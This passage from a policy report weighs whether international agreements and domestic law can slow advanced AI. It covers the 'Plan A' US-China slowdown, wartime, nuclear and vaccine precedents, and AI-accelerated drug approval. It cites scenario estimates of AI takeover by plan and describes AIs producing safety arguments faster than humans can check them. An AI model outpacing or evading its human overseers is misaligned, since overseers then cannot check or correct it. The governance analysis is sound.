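Alexander says America is wise because the story makes it so, while its rivals have to behave believably and cheat when it benefits them. The scenario therefore gives China reasons to consent. Beijing has been worrying about unemployment, social disorder and an AI that nobody controls. It also fears what the United States might do if it got superintelligence first, and since China is losing the race, an enforced tie would be an improvement.

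*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, disputes the last reason. The critic put America's lead in AI models at perhaps eight months in 2026, with China ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident China might doubt that a few months' lead could be decisive, and might refuse one of the most intrusive agreements in history. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the country that is behind has more to gain from one. That is probably true, but it means the two countries may not want the deal at the same time.

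American consent is a bigger gap in the argument because the story assumes it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. It is reasonable to write a proposal that assumes its own adoption and explores what would follow, but the rules in Plan A have to last from 2029 to 2040, through at least two presidential elections, so the American government must keep making good decisions long after it signs.

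American politics could also lead the government to take over the AI companies. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why this wouldn't happen, given how unpopular the companies are, and cited the Defense Production Act as the legal authority. The act no longer lets a president requisition a company, so a takeover would be harder than the reader suggests. Still, candidates competing to sound tough on AI might well prefer it to a more complicated treaty with China.

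### Settling disputes and keeping the deal alive

Plan A describes how to count chips in much more detail than how to settle disagreements. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem with it, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, the countries ban a training method when a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

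The critic thinks governments would be reluctant to sign on those terms, because agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with procedures, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system does. The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would accept a better design, and thought even a loose arrangement would improve on the current situation. The WTO is not a very encouraging model either, because a formal court may not hold a great power to a deal it no longer wants. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

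The plan relies on a threat instead. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to take the Chinese machines, and China would destroy them first. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. The critic objects that a nuclear launch shows up on radar, whereas experts would disagree about whether an advance in AI was dangerous. A leader might also attack the data centres for an unrelated reason, such as believing that the other country's economy depended on them more.

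Plan A doesn't assume that strict law will last indefinitely. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years, and that the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. If China secretly kept 1.5% of its chips, he says, a hidden project would need more than ten years to build a decisively powerful AI. But chips and algorithms would keep improving until dangerous systems needed too little hardware for inspectors to find. Plan A therefore proposes using the delay within a decade or so.

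According to Friedman, the scenario's authors estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6% annually, and the agreement would have a just under even chance of lasting intact from 2029 to 2040. The authors put the odds of adoption at 3–15%, so the chance that governments both sign the agreement and keep it intact until 2040 would be roughly 1.5–7%.

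If the agreement collapsed, the result could be worse than never having had it. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this problem "dry tinder". Under Plan A, companies accumulate huge amounts of computing power that only the law prevents them from using to improve AI quickly. If the law failed, they could redirect it almost at once. The LessWrong reviewer is less worried, because researchers would by then know more about making AI safe, which might matter more than the speed. Larsen suggests a version that limits computing power itself, which would also be easier to enforce. His team estimates that cutting computing power to a tenth would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8.

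### What the stricter law would cost in privacy

Inspectors can't check how companies use their chips without seeing much of the data that passes through them. According to the critic, governments could read AI traffic as plain text by tapping optical cables. The equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide could serve consumers with a guarantee that nobody stored their queries, and another 100 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. Up to 100 billion would offer neither. On those figures, only about one chip in a million would offer the full guarantee, while people used AI for business plans and election campaigns.

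Alexander responded to the surveillance complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which compares the chip rules to those on controlled substances. The rules would cover specialised AI chips. They could exempt ordinary phones and computers, because training one leading model would require linking 5–10% of all those in the world, which no one could do secretly. This addresses the fear that inspectors would search people's homes, but not the fear that officials would read what people typed into a licensed data centre. On the second fear, the scenario's author conceded that a government could adopt Plan A and then drop the privacy rules. He argued that the other plans carry the same danger, and that Plan A at least spreads leading AI among more companies and countries. He also said that Plan A would still work with far more private use.

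### How the outcome changes with the law

Plan A has four main alternatives, which rely on law to very different degrees. Hamamoto reports Lifland's comparison of them, which assumes that the United States attempts each from early 2029. The comparison gives no figures for an indefinite halt. Lifland is not at all confident in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the other plans he scored.

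| Plan | Role of law | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | International agreement and inspected data centres | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | American projects merge under the president | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | American rules and export controls, without a deal | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
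| C: burn the lead | No domestic regulation; the leading company slows itself | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | Near-maximum speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

The authors who recommend the strictest law also think the race is the most likely outcome. Domestic rules, the difference between C and C+, add only about five months and five percentage points. Including China and inspections adds another four and a half years and 27 points. By these estimates, American law can't do much without a deal with China.

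Kokotajlo nevertheless told Rodriguez that he now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. This is consistent with the estimates, because domestic law might be the easiest route to an agreement. But it is somewhat at odds with the story, in which analysts warn the president that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage. If the United States can safely go first, race pressure is weaker than the scenario assumes. Larsen says he and his colleagues are especially uncertain about American domestic governance, since it is a political question outside their expertise.

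### Scenarios for planners

Other organisations publish sets of futures without recommending one. A planner can compare futures that have the same technology but different government responses to see which outcomes depend on law. The set can't show how likely each future is. Its designers choose futures that differ from one another, so being one of five doesn't give a future a 20% chance.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* builds five scenarios on two variables, one of which is whether AI that automates research makes capabilities grow rapidly. It argues that commercial incentives and geopolitical rivalry push towards loose rules because both encourage superficial shortcuts. Its main argument for intervention is that power may concentrate among the companies that control models, chips and data centres, which would threaten the European Union's economic security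 and sovereignty. The think tank sees open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as one protection against this, provided society can defend itself against misuse. Plan A, by contrast, bans new advanced open-weight models. A law that is strict about misuse can therefore make the concentration of power worse.

In October 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how widely people use it, among other things. Regulation is only part of each story, so this report's account of whether legal barriers fall or hold is an inference from the events.

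| Future in 2030 | What happens | Likely direction of regulation, and cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open-source models cause accidents and help criminals | Tightens after the harm, but is hard to enforce once anyone can copy the models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs and the public turns against them | Tightens, because of voters' anger about work |
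| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems spread, including tools made for crime | Loosens in practice, because the authorities can't keep up |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A system advertised as AGI passes the agreed safety checks, but people doubt that the checks are enough | Holds on paper, because the system meets the requirements |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and most people are indifferent | Holds, because there is little pressure to change it |

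Each of these futures could happen without a president signing a waiver. In the "Wild West", the rules weaken because there are too many systems to police, which doesn't require a race between countries. The knife-edge future is harder for a regulator to recognise because the company has obeyed every rule and the AI has passed every test.

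## Whether war, rivalry and emergency have loosened safety law before

Fear of a rival features in all the main scenarios, but they differ on which rules it would loosen. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* predict that it would loosen the rules on factories and power plants more than those on doctors or medicines. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would make countries compete to lower safety standards for civilian AI. This disagreement leaves open whether a frightened government would relax only the rules on factories and weapons, or also those that protect patients, workers and neighbours.

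Three American precedents help show whether war, rivalry and emergency have loosened safety law: the mobilization of 1941 to 1945, civilian nuclear power during the Cold War, and the Covid-19 vaccines. They are less useful for judging what China would do. In each case it matters who gets hurt when the government relaxes a rule. It may be taxpayers, who pay more without competitive bidding, or a ship's crew, who can drown if their ship isn't inspected.

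### The United States at war

Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the *First War Powers Act, 1941*. It let President Roosevelt move duties between federal agencies and suspended any law that conflicted with these moves. The act's other main power freed agencies from ordinary contract law, which helped the Manhattan Project. This power had a few limits, mostly to protect taxpayers. Agencies could not pay contractors their costs plus a percentage, which would have rewarded waste, and still had to follow the legal caps on profits.

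The *Second War Powers Act, 1942*, which became law on 27 March 1942, gave the government much more power over private business. It let the president allocate scarce materials, and it also included the powers over land and military orders that the Manhattan Project relied on.

One part of the act dealt directly with safety. If the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy asked, the officials responsible for ship inspection had to waive the navigation and inspection laws as far as the Secretary thought necessary. Congress was more careful about roads, letting federal regulators direct how trucking companies used their vehicles only within state limits on size and weight.

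For most civilians, the war brought a great increase in regulation. *Defensive War*, part of a history of the government's war programme, counts about 350 orders that limited or banned the manufacture or use of particular goods, and about 400 more that kept scarce materials out of products such as baby carriages. By June 1942, manufacturers were sending Washington as many as 130,000 applications a week for priority in buying supplies.

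The US government froze car sales on 1 January 1942. The Henry Ford's *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car Made for the Duration* dates Ford's last V-8 to 10 February, and the whole industry stopped making cars for the public on 22 February. According to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, this left a stockpile of 520,000 vehicles for drivers the government considered essential, and only 30,000 remained by April 1944. The government also rationed petrol and tyres and set a national speed limit of 35 miles per hour. Road deaths fell from about 40,000 in 1941 to about 24,000 in 1943, mostly because people drove much less.

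Car factories therefore converted to war work largely because the government had banned their normal business. In a special zone, by contrast, the government lets a willing company build.

### How long conversion took

Roosevelt began organising defence production in May 1940, when Germany invaded France, but civilian car production continued for another 21 months. In *Arsenal in Transition*, a study of the car industry's conversion, Wanek (2026) attributes much of the delay to weak government authority. Car sales were recovering from the Depression, and carmakers thought defence contracts were riskier than their usual business.

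In April 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who was running defence production, proposed a 20% cut in car output. The companies largely agreed, partly because he measured the cut from a record year, so they would lose few real sales. A competing agency then announced a 50% cut without consulting his staff. After much argument, Knudsen ordered a 43% cut for the year starting in August 1941. Wanek also describes practical obstacles, such as changing military designs and a shortage of suitable machine tools.

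When Japan attacked, the United States was devoting about 15% of its industrial production to war. Output grew modestly in the first half of 1942 and rapidly by the end of the year. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) dates the peak of munitions production to late 1943 and early 1944.

*AI 2027* uses the conversion of car factories to war production as its model and supposes superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster. Factories took roughly ten months to go from the end of car production to rapid growth in war output. A fifth of that is two months, which is close to the three months the zones need in the slowdown ending. On this measure, the scenario's timetable follows from its assumption about managers.

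The 21 months before February 1942 are harder to compress, because officials and companies spent much of them arguing about authority and profit. *AI 2027* gives a plausible reason why profit would cause less delay. Its factory owners expect to make so much from robots that they compete to work with OpenBrain, whereas the carmakers of 1941 earned more from cars than they expected to earn from tanks. Its treatment of authority is weaker, because it never settles who could approve the zones.

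Speed also caused shortages and delays. Once Congress had removed the usual limits on spending, the military and other agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts in six months, more than the whole economy had produced in its best previous year. Companies could not deliver everything on time. *Defensive War* describes locomotive works that switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and new factories that could not get workers or materials. A government that waived every permit for robot factories could easily produce a similar scramble for steel, turbines and chips.

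### Which protections gave way, and which came back

Antitrust law began to loosen before the United States entered World War II. TIME reported that in 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson promised not to prosecute industry committees that defence officials had approved. After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt shelved any antitrust suit that interfered with production, which TIME's *U.S. At War* described as a small concession to business. But he also wanted to extend the time limit for prosecutions so that the government could still punish guilty companies after the war. Congress suspended the limit in October 1942.

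Workers lost more protection than consumers did. Many states relaxed their limits on women's hours and night work in war plants. New York granted particular employers dispensations, which were waivers in the strict sense. A new National War Labor Board had the final say over most labour disputes and wages. In 1943 Congress overrode Roosevelt's veto of a bill that let presidents seize plants that strikes had shut down.

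Some labour law survived. Opponents tried and failed to suspend the federal rule on overtime pay after 40 hours. The *Second War Powers Act, 1942* made clear that the navy's negotiated contracts did not count as ordinary open-market purchases, which kept them under a 1936 law that bans dangerous or insanitary working conditions in government contract work.

Manufacturing still became more dangerous, with disabling injuries rising from about 15 per million hours worked in 1940 to about 20 in 1943. Long shifts and millions of inexperienced workers explain much of the increase, so it is a poor measure of the legal changes' effect. But it does show that work can become more dangerous in an emergency even when most safety law stays in place.

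Food and drug law became stricter during the war. Two weeks after Pearl Harbor, Congress required the FDA to certify every batch of insulin, because the patent that had let the University of Toronto control its quality was about to expire. In July 1945 it did the same for penicillin, which the armed forces had urgently wanted throughout the war. But there was less drug law to waive than there is today. Under the 1938 rules, a company had to show a new drug was safe but not that it worked, and could normally start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

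Both War Powers Acts had time limits. Most of the second was due to expire at the end of 1944, when the older laws would apply again unchanged. Congress extended that deadline, and the U.S. Code (2000) records changes to it in December 1944, December 1945, June 1946 and March 1947. The government lifted most restrictions on civilian goods soon after Japan surrendered, and the U.S. Code (2001) lists the president's power to prioritise defence orders as terminated.

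Congress revived two of these powers in 1950, during the Korean War. It put the power over defence orders into the Defense Production Act and brought back the waiver for shipping laws, this time without an expiry date. Administrations still use the waiver, mainly to let foreign ships carry fuel between American ports after hurricanes.

The war therefore supports *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner on industrial rules, which Congress loosened within weeks of an attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor on medicines. None of these authors pays much attention to factory workers, whose position was somewhere in between.

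### Nuclear power during the Cold War

The main historical evidence in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is that nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, led to no race between countries. They add that because the danger was local, nuclear power met a backlash in many countries that severely limited it.

There was some rivalry over nuclear power in the 1950s. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its electricity grid in June 1954, and Britain opened a much larger station in October 1956. American officials worried about losing prestige and export markets. In 1956, partly because of foreign progress, the Senate passed a bill for the government to build large reactors itself. The House rejected it, so the government had to persuade private companies to build them.

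The companies' main worry was liability. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and reactor manufacturers threatened to leave the business.

Congress responded that September with the Price-Anderson Act. Power companies had to buy all the private insurance they could get, and the government promised another $500 million. The act capped total liability for a single accident at $560 million, 8% of the property damage in the commission's worst case. It left every safety requirement in place, but moved most of the cost of a catastrophe from the companies to the victims, unless Congress later chose to help them.

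The safety review itself also came under pressure. In 1956 the commission let a group of companies start building an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit, even though its expert committee had warned that there wasn't enough information to be sure the plant could operate there without danger to the public. Unions sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the commission in 1961. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though the accident released little radiation.

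This case is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because an agency that wanted to develop a technology quickly had discounted a local danger. But Congress's reaction supports them. Angry members used the same 1957 act that reduced the industry's liability to tighten its licensing. The act made the expert committee permanent and required publication of its reports and public hearings on reactor licences.

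Reactor licensing became much stricter in the 1970s. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had not properly applied the new National Environmental Policy Act, and the ruling held up licences for well over a year. Congress split the commission in 1974 so that one agency would no longer both promote and regulate reactors. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the new regulator paused licensing and added many requirements. Construction times roughly doubled between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s, although high interest rates and bad management also contributed.

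The oil embargo of October 1973 put these rules under pressure. President Nixon asked for nuclear plants to start operating after six years instead of ten, but they took longer. Congress did loosen the law for oil that November, when it declared that the Alaska pipeline met the requirements of the environmental policy act and barred most further lawsuits against it. Senators had narrowly approved the main provision in July, before the embargo, so the emergency probably sped up a decision that was already likely. France responded to the embargo by building more than 50 reactors in about 15 years. Its utility was state-owned, and local opponents had few ways to stop a plant. The effect of an emergency seems to depend a good deal on who can sue.

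Soviet engineers built reactors such as those at Chernobyl without the full containment buildings that were standard in the United States. American regulators didn't drop that standard to keep up. On safety standards for power plants, Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly right that there was no race.

Their distinction between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is less clear in uranium mining. The Atomic Energy Commission bought ore for its bombs, and federal researchers knew in the 1950s that the miners were breathing dangerous amounts of radon, a radioactive gas. The commission maintained that it had no authority over mine safety. No federal radon limit applied until 1967, when the Labor Secretary set one under the same 1936 law that had protected workers on navy contracts. In 1990 Congress apologised and offered compensation to the miners and to people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests.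 These people were civilians, but their work or homes had exposed them to the hazards of a military programme. Workers in a special zone that made both household robots and drones could be in a similar position.

The liability cap has lasted far longer than the rivalry that encouraged it. Congress first approved it for ten years and has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. The industry now pays for damages up to the limit of about $16 billion, so the cap helps it less than it did in 1957. However, nuclear power is a fairly weak test of the fast scenarios, because most of the strategic rivalry was over weapons, and leading in power stations did not give a country a decisive military advantage.

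### Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 was killing thousands of people every day, which gave governments a reason to skip vaccine tests. Countries were also racing to have a vaccine first. Russia approved one on 11 August 2020 after trials on 76 people, and named it Sputnik V after the satellite that had embarrassed the United States in 1957. China had already allowed its armed forces to use a vaccine before large trials of it began.

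In March 2020, the US health secretary protected companies that made, distributed or gave Covid vaccines and treatments from most lawsuits. The secretary didn't need a new vote in Congress, which had already granted this emergency power in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, passed during fears of a bird flu pandemic. An injured person could sue only for wilful misconduct, and otherwise had to apply to a federal compensation programme, which has paid very few claims for Covid vaccines.

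This protection mattered because companies were preparing to inject hundreds of millions of healthy people. Without it, they might have waited for more data or demanded a higher price. But it probably saved less time than how the government and companies organised the work.

A vaccine normally goes through small safety trials, then larger ones, then a final one with thousands of people. Companies usually pause between these stages to study the results and raise money, and they build full-scale production only when they expect to succeed. In 2020, Covid-19 vaccine makers overlapped the stages and started manufacturing while the final trials were still running. The US government ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, taxpayers would have paid for doses to throw away, but nobody would have received an untested product. No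 approval law had required companies to wait before building their factories, and they normally did so only to avoid losing money.

The large trials remained, with Pfizer and its partner BioNTech enrolling about 44,000 people and Moderna about 30,000. Half the participants in each trial received a placebo. In the Pfizer trial, 162 people given the placebo and 8 given the vaccine fell ill with Covid-19, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162).

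These trials were faster because they were large. The number of cases depends on how many people take part and for how long, so a trial with a tenth of the participants would have needed about ten times as long to collect the same evidence. The government could therefore speed up the trials by paying for larger ones. The virus's rapid spread also helped, but most diseases would not spread as quickly.

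The rules came under strong political pressure in the autumn because President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. In October the FDA published a requirement that companies follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose, which made a decision before the election practically impossible. The White House had resisted the requirement for weeks before letting it stand, and Trump called it a political attack. On 11 December the FDA gave the Pfizer vaccine emergency authorisation, a temporary permission that normally requires less evidence than full approval.

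The agency also kept the power to stop a vaccine, so the legal barrier held in the sense that failure could still stop the project. A trial with 22,000 vaccinated people can completely miss a side effect that occurs once in 7,000 people, and will almost certainly miss a much rarer one. In April 2021 regulators found six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million people who had received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. They paused its use for ten days and later restricted it.

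Russia's head start did not make the United States drop its trials, and it gave Russia little advantage. A year after approving Sputnik V, Russia had given a first dose to roughly a quarter of its population, while the United States had reached more than half. Many Russians didn't trust the vaccine, partly because it was approved before its trials were finished. A government that needs people to volunteer for an injection therefore has its own reason to keep the trials. That reason doesn't apply to safety rules for a robot factory, because the government doesn't need the neighbours to volunteer for anything.

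The rush to produce vaccines delayed treatment for some other patients. The government used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine manufacturers priority, and in December 2020 this displaced production of Tepezza, a drug for an eye disease caused by thyroid problems. Patients had to wait several months for it, even though no official had changed a rule about the drug.

The Covid response most closely resembles the fast but compulsory FDA reviews in *AI 2027*. It also partly supports Aschenbrenner's comparison with the pandemic. Congress and the White House spent enormous sums within weeks, but they were much less willing to remove the testing that the money paid for.

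### How an AI race would differ

The clearest cases of loosening had quite different triggers, and several of the changes outlasted the emergency.

| Legal change | Trigger | Who made it | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust suits shelved | Defence orders, then war | Attorney general, president | After the war |
| Ship inspections waived | War | Congress, at the military's request in each case | Late 1940s, then revived in 1950 without an end date |
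| Nuclear liability capped | Insurers' refusal and foreign competition | Congress | Still in force, until 2065 |
| Lawsuits over the Alaska pipeline barred | Long delays and an oil shortage | Congress | Permanent for that pipeline |
| Vaccine makers protected from lawsuits | Pandemic | Health secretary, under a law of 2005 | Still in force, until the end of 2029 |

Only the shipping waiver removed a safety inspection. In the two liability cases, the government kept the test but reduced what a company would owe if the test missed a problem. Fear of a rival could therefore affect liability for AI well before it affected medical approval, although none of the main scenarios discusses liability in much detail.

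The attack on Pearl Harbor triggered the largest of these changes. *Defensive War* describes how it ended a long political argument almost overnight. The Senate declared war on Japan without a dissenting vote, and the House with only one. Before then, Germany's conquest of much of Europe had led American carmakers to accept only a partial cut in production. Officials still appealed to rivalry after the attack. *Conversion*, a wartime government pamphlet, told readers that the country was five years behind the Axis powers. By then, though, the government could compel companies instead of having to persuade them.

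An AI race might never have such a moment. If a rival took the lead on a test of programming ability, no one would die, and experts would disagree about what the lead meant. A disaster involving AI could come first, but that might well tighten the law, as Three Mile Island did. People would probably react differently to an enemy's attack than to an accident at an American company. If Chinese hackers used a stolen American model to shut down hospitals, the incident would be both, and politicians could cite it to argue for either faster development or stricter rules.

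Governments sometimes change the law because of a threat that hasn't arrived. In early 1976, a soldier in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, and scientists feared a pandemic like that of 1918. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government responsible for claims over vaccine injuries. Congress acted partly because of an outbreak of pneumonia at a veterans' convention in Philadelphia, which people at first suspected was swine flu.

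The swine flu pandemic feared in 1976 never came. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, and the government stopped the programme in December after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Taxpayers paid compensation for years. This is probably the closest precedent for a waiver based on a forecast about AI. Congress acted within months on evidence that experts disputed, but it changed only who would pay for injuries, and the programme ended once the harm was visible. An AI programme might be harder to stop, because officials could keep arguing that a rival was about to catch up.

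Surveys also find many more Americans worried about AI than excited about it. That makes nuclear power in the 1970s a better comparison than tanks in 1942, which most Americans wanted, or vaccines in 2021, which enough Americans wanted for the programme to work. Nuclear licensing rules became stricter even during an oil emergency, because local opponents could use hearings and courts to resist the president's timetable. The zones in *AI 2027* would face similar opposition if their neighbours could still use those hearings and courts.

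The most important difference may be what the companies want. Roosevelt's officials had to force carmakers to give up a profitable business, and the carmakers were eager to end the controls when the war ended. AI companies would profit from looser rules on data centres and factories, so they would have reason to ask for a waiver early and defend it afterwards. The nuclear industry has successfully defended its liability cap for almost 70 years.

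## Whether AI could speed up the legal process itself

A company that can't get a waiver could still try to comply with the law very quickly. Its AI might draft an application in an afternoon, the agency's AI might check it overnight, and an official might sign it the next morning. The rule would remain in force but cause hardly any delay. The scenarios differ on whether this could happen, and the answer doesn't depend on whether governments give in to race pressure.

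*AI 2027* assumes that AI can speed up most of the process. By mid-2028 in the race ending, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. In the slowdown ending, AIs write most of the tests and safety arguments for Safer-4, and the human researchers who are supposed to judge this work can't keep up with it.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute some of the delay to missing knowledge. They argue that AI will probably need experiments on people or organisations to extend scientific knowledge, in fields from drug testing to economic policy. Because such experiments can harm the people involved, they say societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale them up quickly. If a regulator asks whether a drug is safe after a year, a well-written application doesn't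 help until people have taken the drug for a year.

### Where the time goes in drug approval

Companies take 7 to 12 years to develop a drug, and the FDA takes some months to review it, Peter Stein said at an industry meeting in June (Eglovitch 2026, in *DIA*). Stein ran the agency's Office of New Drugs from 2018 to 2025.

For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA spends up to 60 days checking that the application is complete. It then aims to decide within ten months under standard review, or six under priority review, which is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The company therefore waits about 12 or 8 months in total. If the active ingredient isn't new, the FDA counts the ten or six months from submission, so *FDA's New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed* (Tobolowsky, Butler and Livornese, 2025) gives an overall range of 6 to 12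 months.

Rentosertib shows how these months compare with the rest of the work. Insilico's AI software shortened the preparation by picking out the protein that the drug blocks and helping design the molecule. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said its fastest projects had gone from nothing to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months. After that, he told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019, and the first Phase 3 patient received a dose almost seven years later.

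The main evidence so far is a trial in which 71 patients at 22 centres took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks (PUMCH, *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*). Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more at the end than at the start, a figure announced by Insilico Medicine (2026). Those on the placebo could breathe out slightly less. This is promising, but each of the four groups had only about 18 people.

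Another drug for the same disease, ziritaxestat, also looked promising at this stage. In a 12-week trial of 23 patients, lung capacity stayed roughly steady in those on the drug but fell in those on the placebo. Its makers then started two Phase 3 trials with about 1,300 patients, and stopped them in 2021 because the drug's benefits no longer justified its risks. *AI Meets IPF* points out that several other late-stage trials in this disease have failed in the past decade. If a government had waived Phase 3 for ziritaxestat, doctors could have prescribed a drug that didn't work.

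The lead investigator on rentosertib's Phase 3 trial expects approval in three to four years if things go well, according to Insilico Medicine. The company's own timetable, as Proffitt reports it, is at the long end of that range:

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating the last patients for a year and getting initial results | to December 2029 | 13 |
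| Preparing the application | to March 2030 | 3 |
| Regulator's review | to September 2030 | 6 |

An instant review would save six of the 48 months, or 12.5%. The regulator in this timetable is probably China's, because Scrip's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported in 2025 that the Phase 3 trial would take place there and that Insilico planned a separate American study. If the same trial led to an American application, the saving would depend on which FDA target applied:

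| Type of review | Months of review | Time saved by instant review, from first Phase 3 patient | Time saved, from late 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA standard | 12 | 22% | 9% |
| FDA priority | 8 | 16% | 6% |
| Insilico's timetable | 6 | 12.5% | 5% |

AI could save more time on enrolment than on review. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals, so each would enrol roughly one patient every four months. If AI searched medical records for suitable patients and halved the 26-month enrolment period, the company would save 13 months, more than twice what an instant review would save. No law sets the length of enrolment, but privacy rules could limit the search, and each extra hospital would need its own approvals and trained staff.

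The year of treatment is much harder to shorten. Enlarging the trial, which sped up the Covid-19 vaccines, wouldn't help, because each patient still has to take the drug or placebo for 52 weeks. AI might find a blood test that predicts within weeks how a patient's lungs will change. But researchers would first have to show that the prediction was reliable, probably by comparing it with the results of long trials.

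Manufacturing adds little to the total time if the company prepares for it during the trial. However, regulators normally want at least 12 months of measurements showing that stored batches of a new drug remain stable, and inspectors may visit the factory before approval. AI can help a company find production faults earlier, but the company still has to wait for the stability measurements.

If AI cut enrolment to one month and made all the paperwork instant, the 48 months would fall to about 14 without any waiver. That makes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument weaker than their essay suggests, at least for a drug like this one. This pace is still too slow for parts of *AI 2027*. In the race ending, most diseases have cures by the end of 2029, about two years after OpenBrain starts using Agent-5. A drug like rentosertib might just make that date if its earlier trials went equally fast. A drug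 to prevent dementia probably wouldn't, because people would have to take it for several years before anyone knew whether it worked.

The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, about one a week, so the weekly arrival of new drugs in *AI 2027* would not by itself overwhelm the agency, though each drug could still face a long wait. If AI designed thousands of good candidates, their makers would compete for the same patients and hospitals for their trials. AI would then help most by choosing better candidates, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

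### What the FDA has changed since 2025

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff a generative AI tool called Elsa, which can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write computer code. The commissioner, Marty Makary, promoted it as a way to speed up reviews. A month later, employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist, so they had to check its answers. In December the agency offered staff AI agents, which can carry out tasks with several steps.

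Any effect of these tools on approval times would be hard to detect, because the FDA lost so many people at the same time. Stein was one of some 3,500 employees who left in the job cuts of April 2025. According to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026), the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, and the shortage was affecting drug companies. If AI only makes up for missing reviewers, companies will see no improvement in approval times.

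Better evidence exists about a scheme that relied mainly on people, the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. Makary announced it in June 2025, and it promised a decision on selected drugs within one to two months. The FDA kept its normal standards for safety and effectiveness, but it asked companies to submit parts of the application early and had a panel of senior officials discuss each drug with the reviewers. It also planned about 60 days of work before submission and a short completeness check, so the whole process would take around four months.

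According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the FDA awarded 22 national priority vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. These results suggest that much of an ordinary review is waiting, which an agency can cut without better AI. They don't show that every drug could move so fast, because the FDA chose which drugs to include, and one of the 12, a treatment for pancreatic cancer, took about as long as breakthrough cancer drugs usually do.

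The vouchers did not guarantee approval. Reuters' *US FDA delays two drug reviews in new voucher program* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA delayed two of the reviews after its scientists raised concerns, including the death of a patient taking one of the drugs. The agency rejected the other drug, Disc Medicine's treatment for a rare disease that makes people painfully sensitive to light. *Disc's once-spurned rare disease drug to get a second chance at approval* (Alvarado, 2026) says that in October the company reported success in a Phase 3 trial and planned to go back to the regulators. This legal barrier held, since the fast review ended in a refusal and Disc went back to work on the evidence.

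PBS reported that George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's drug director, declined to sign off on approvals under the scheme because of questions about its legality. Critics suspected the agency of favouring companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices.

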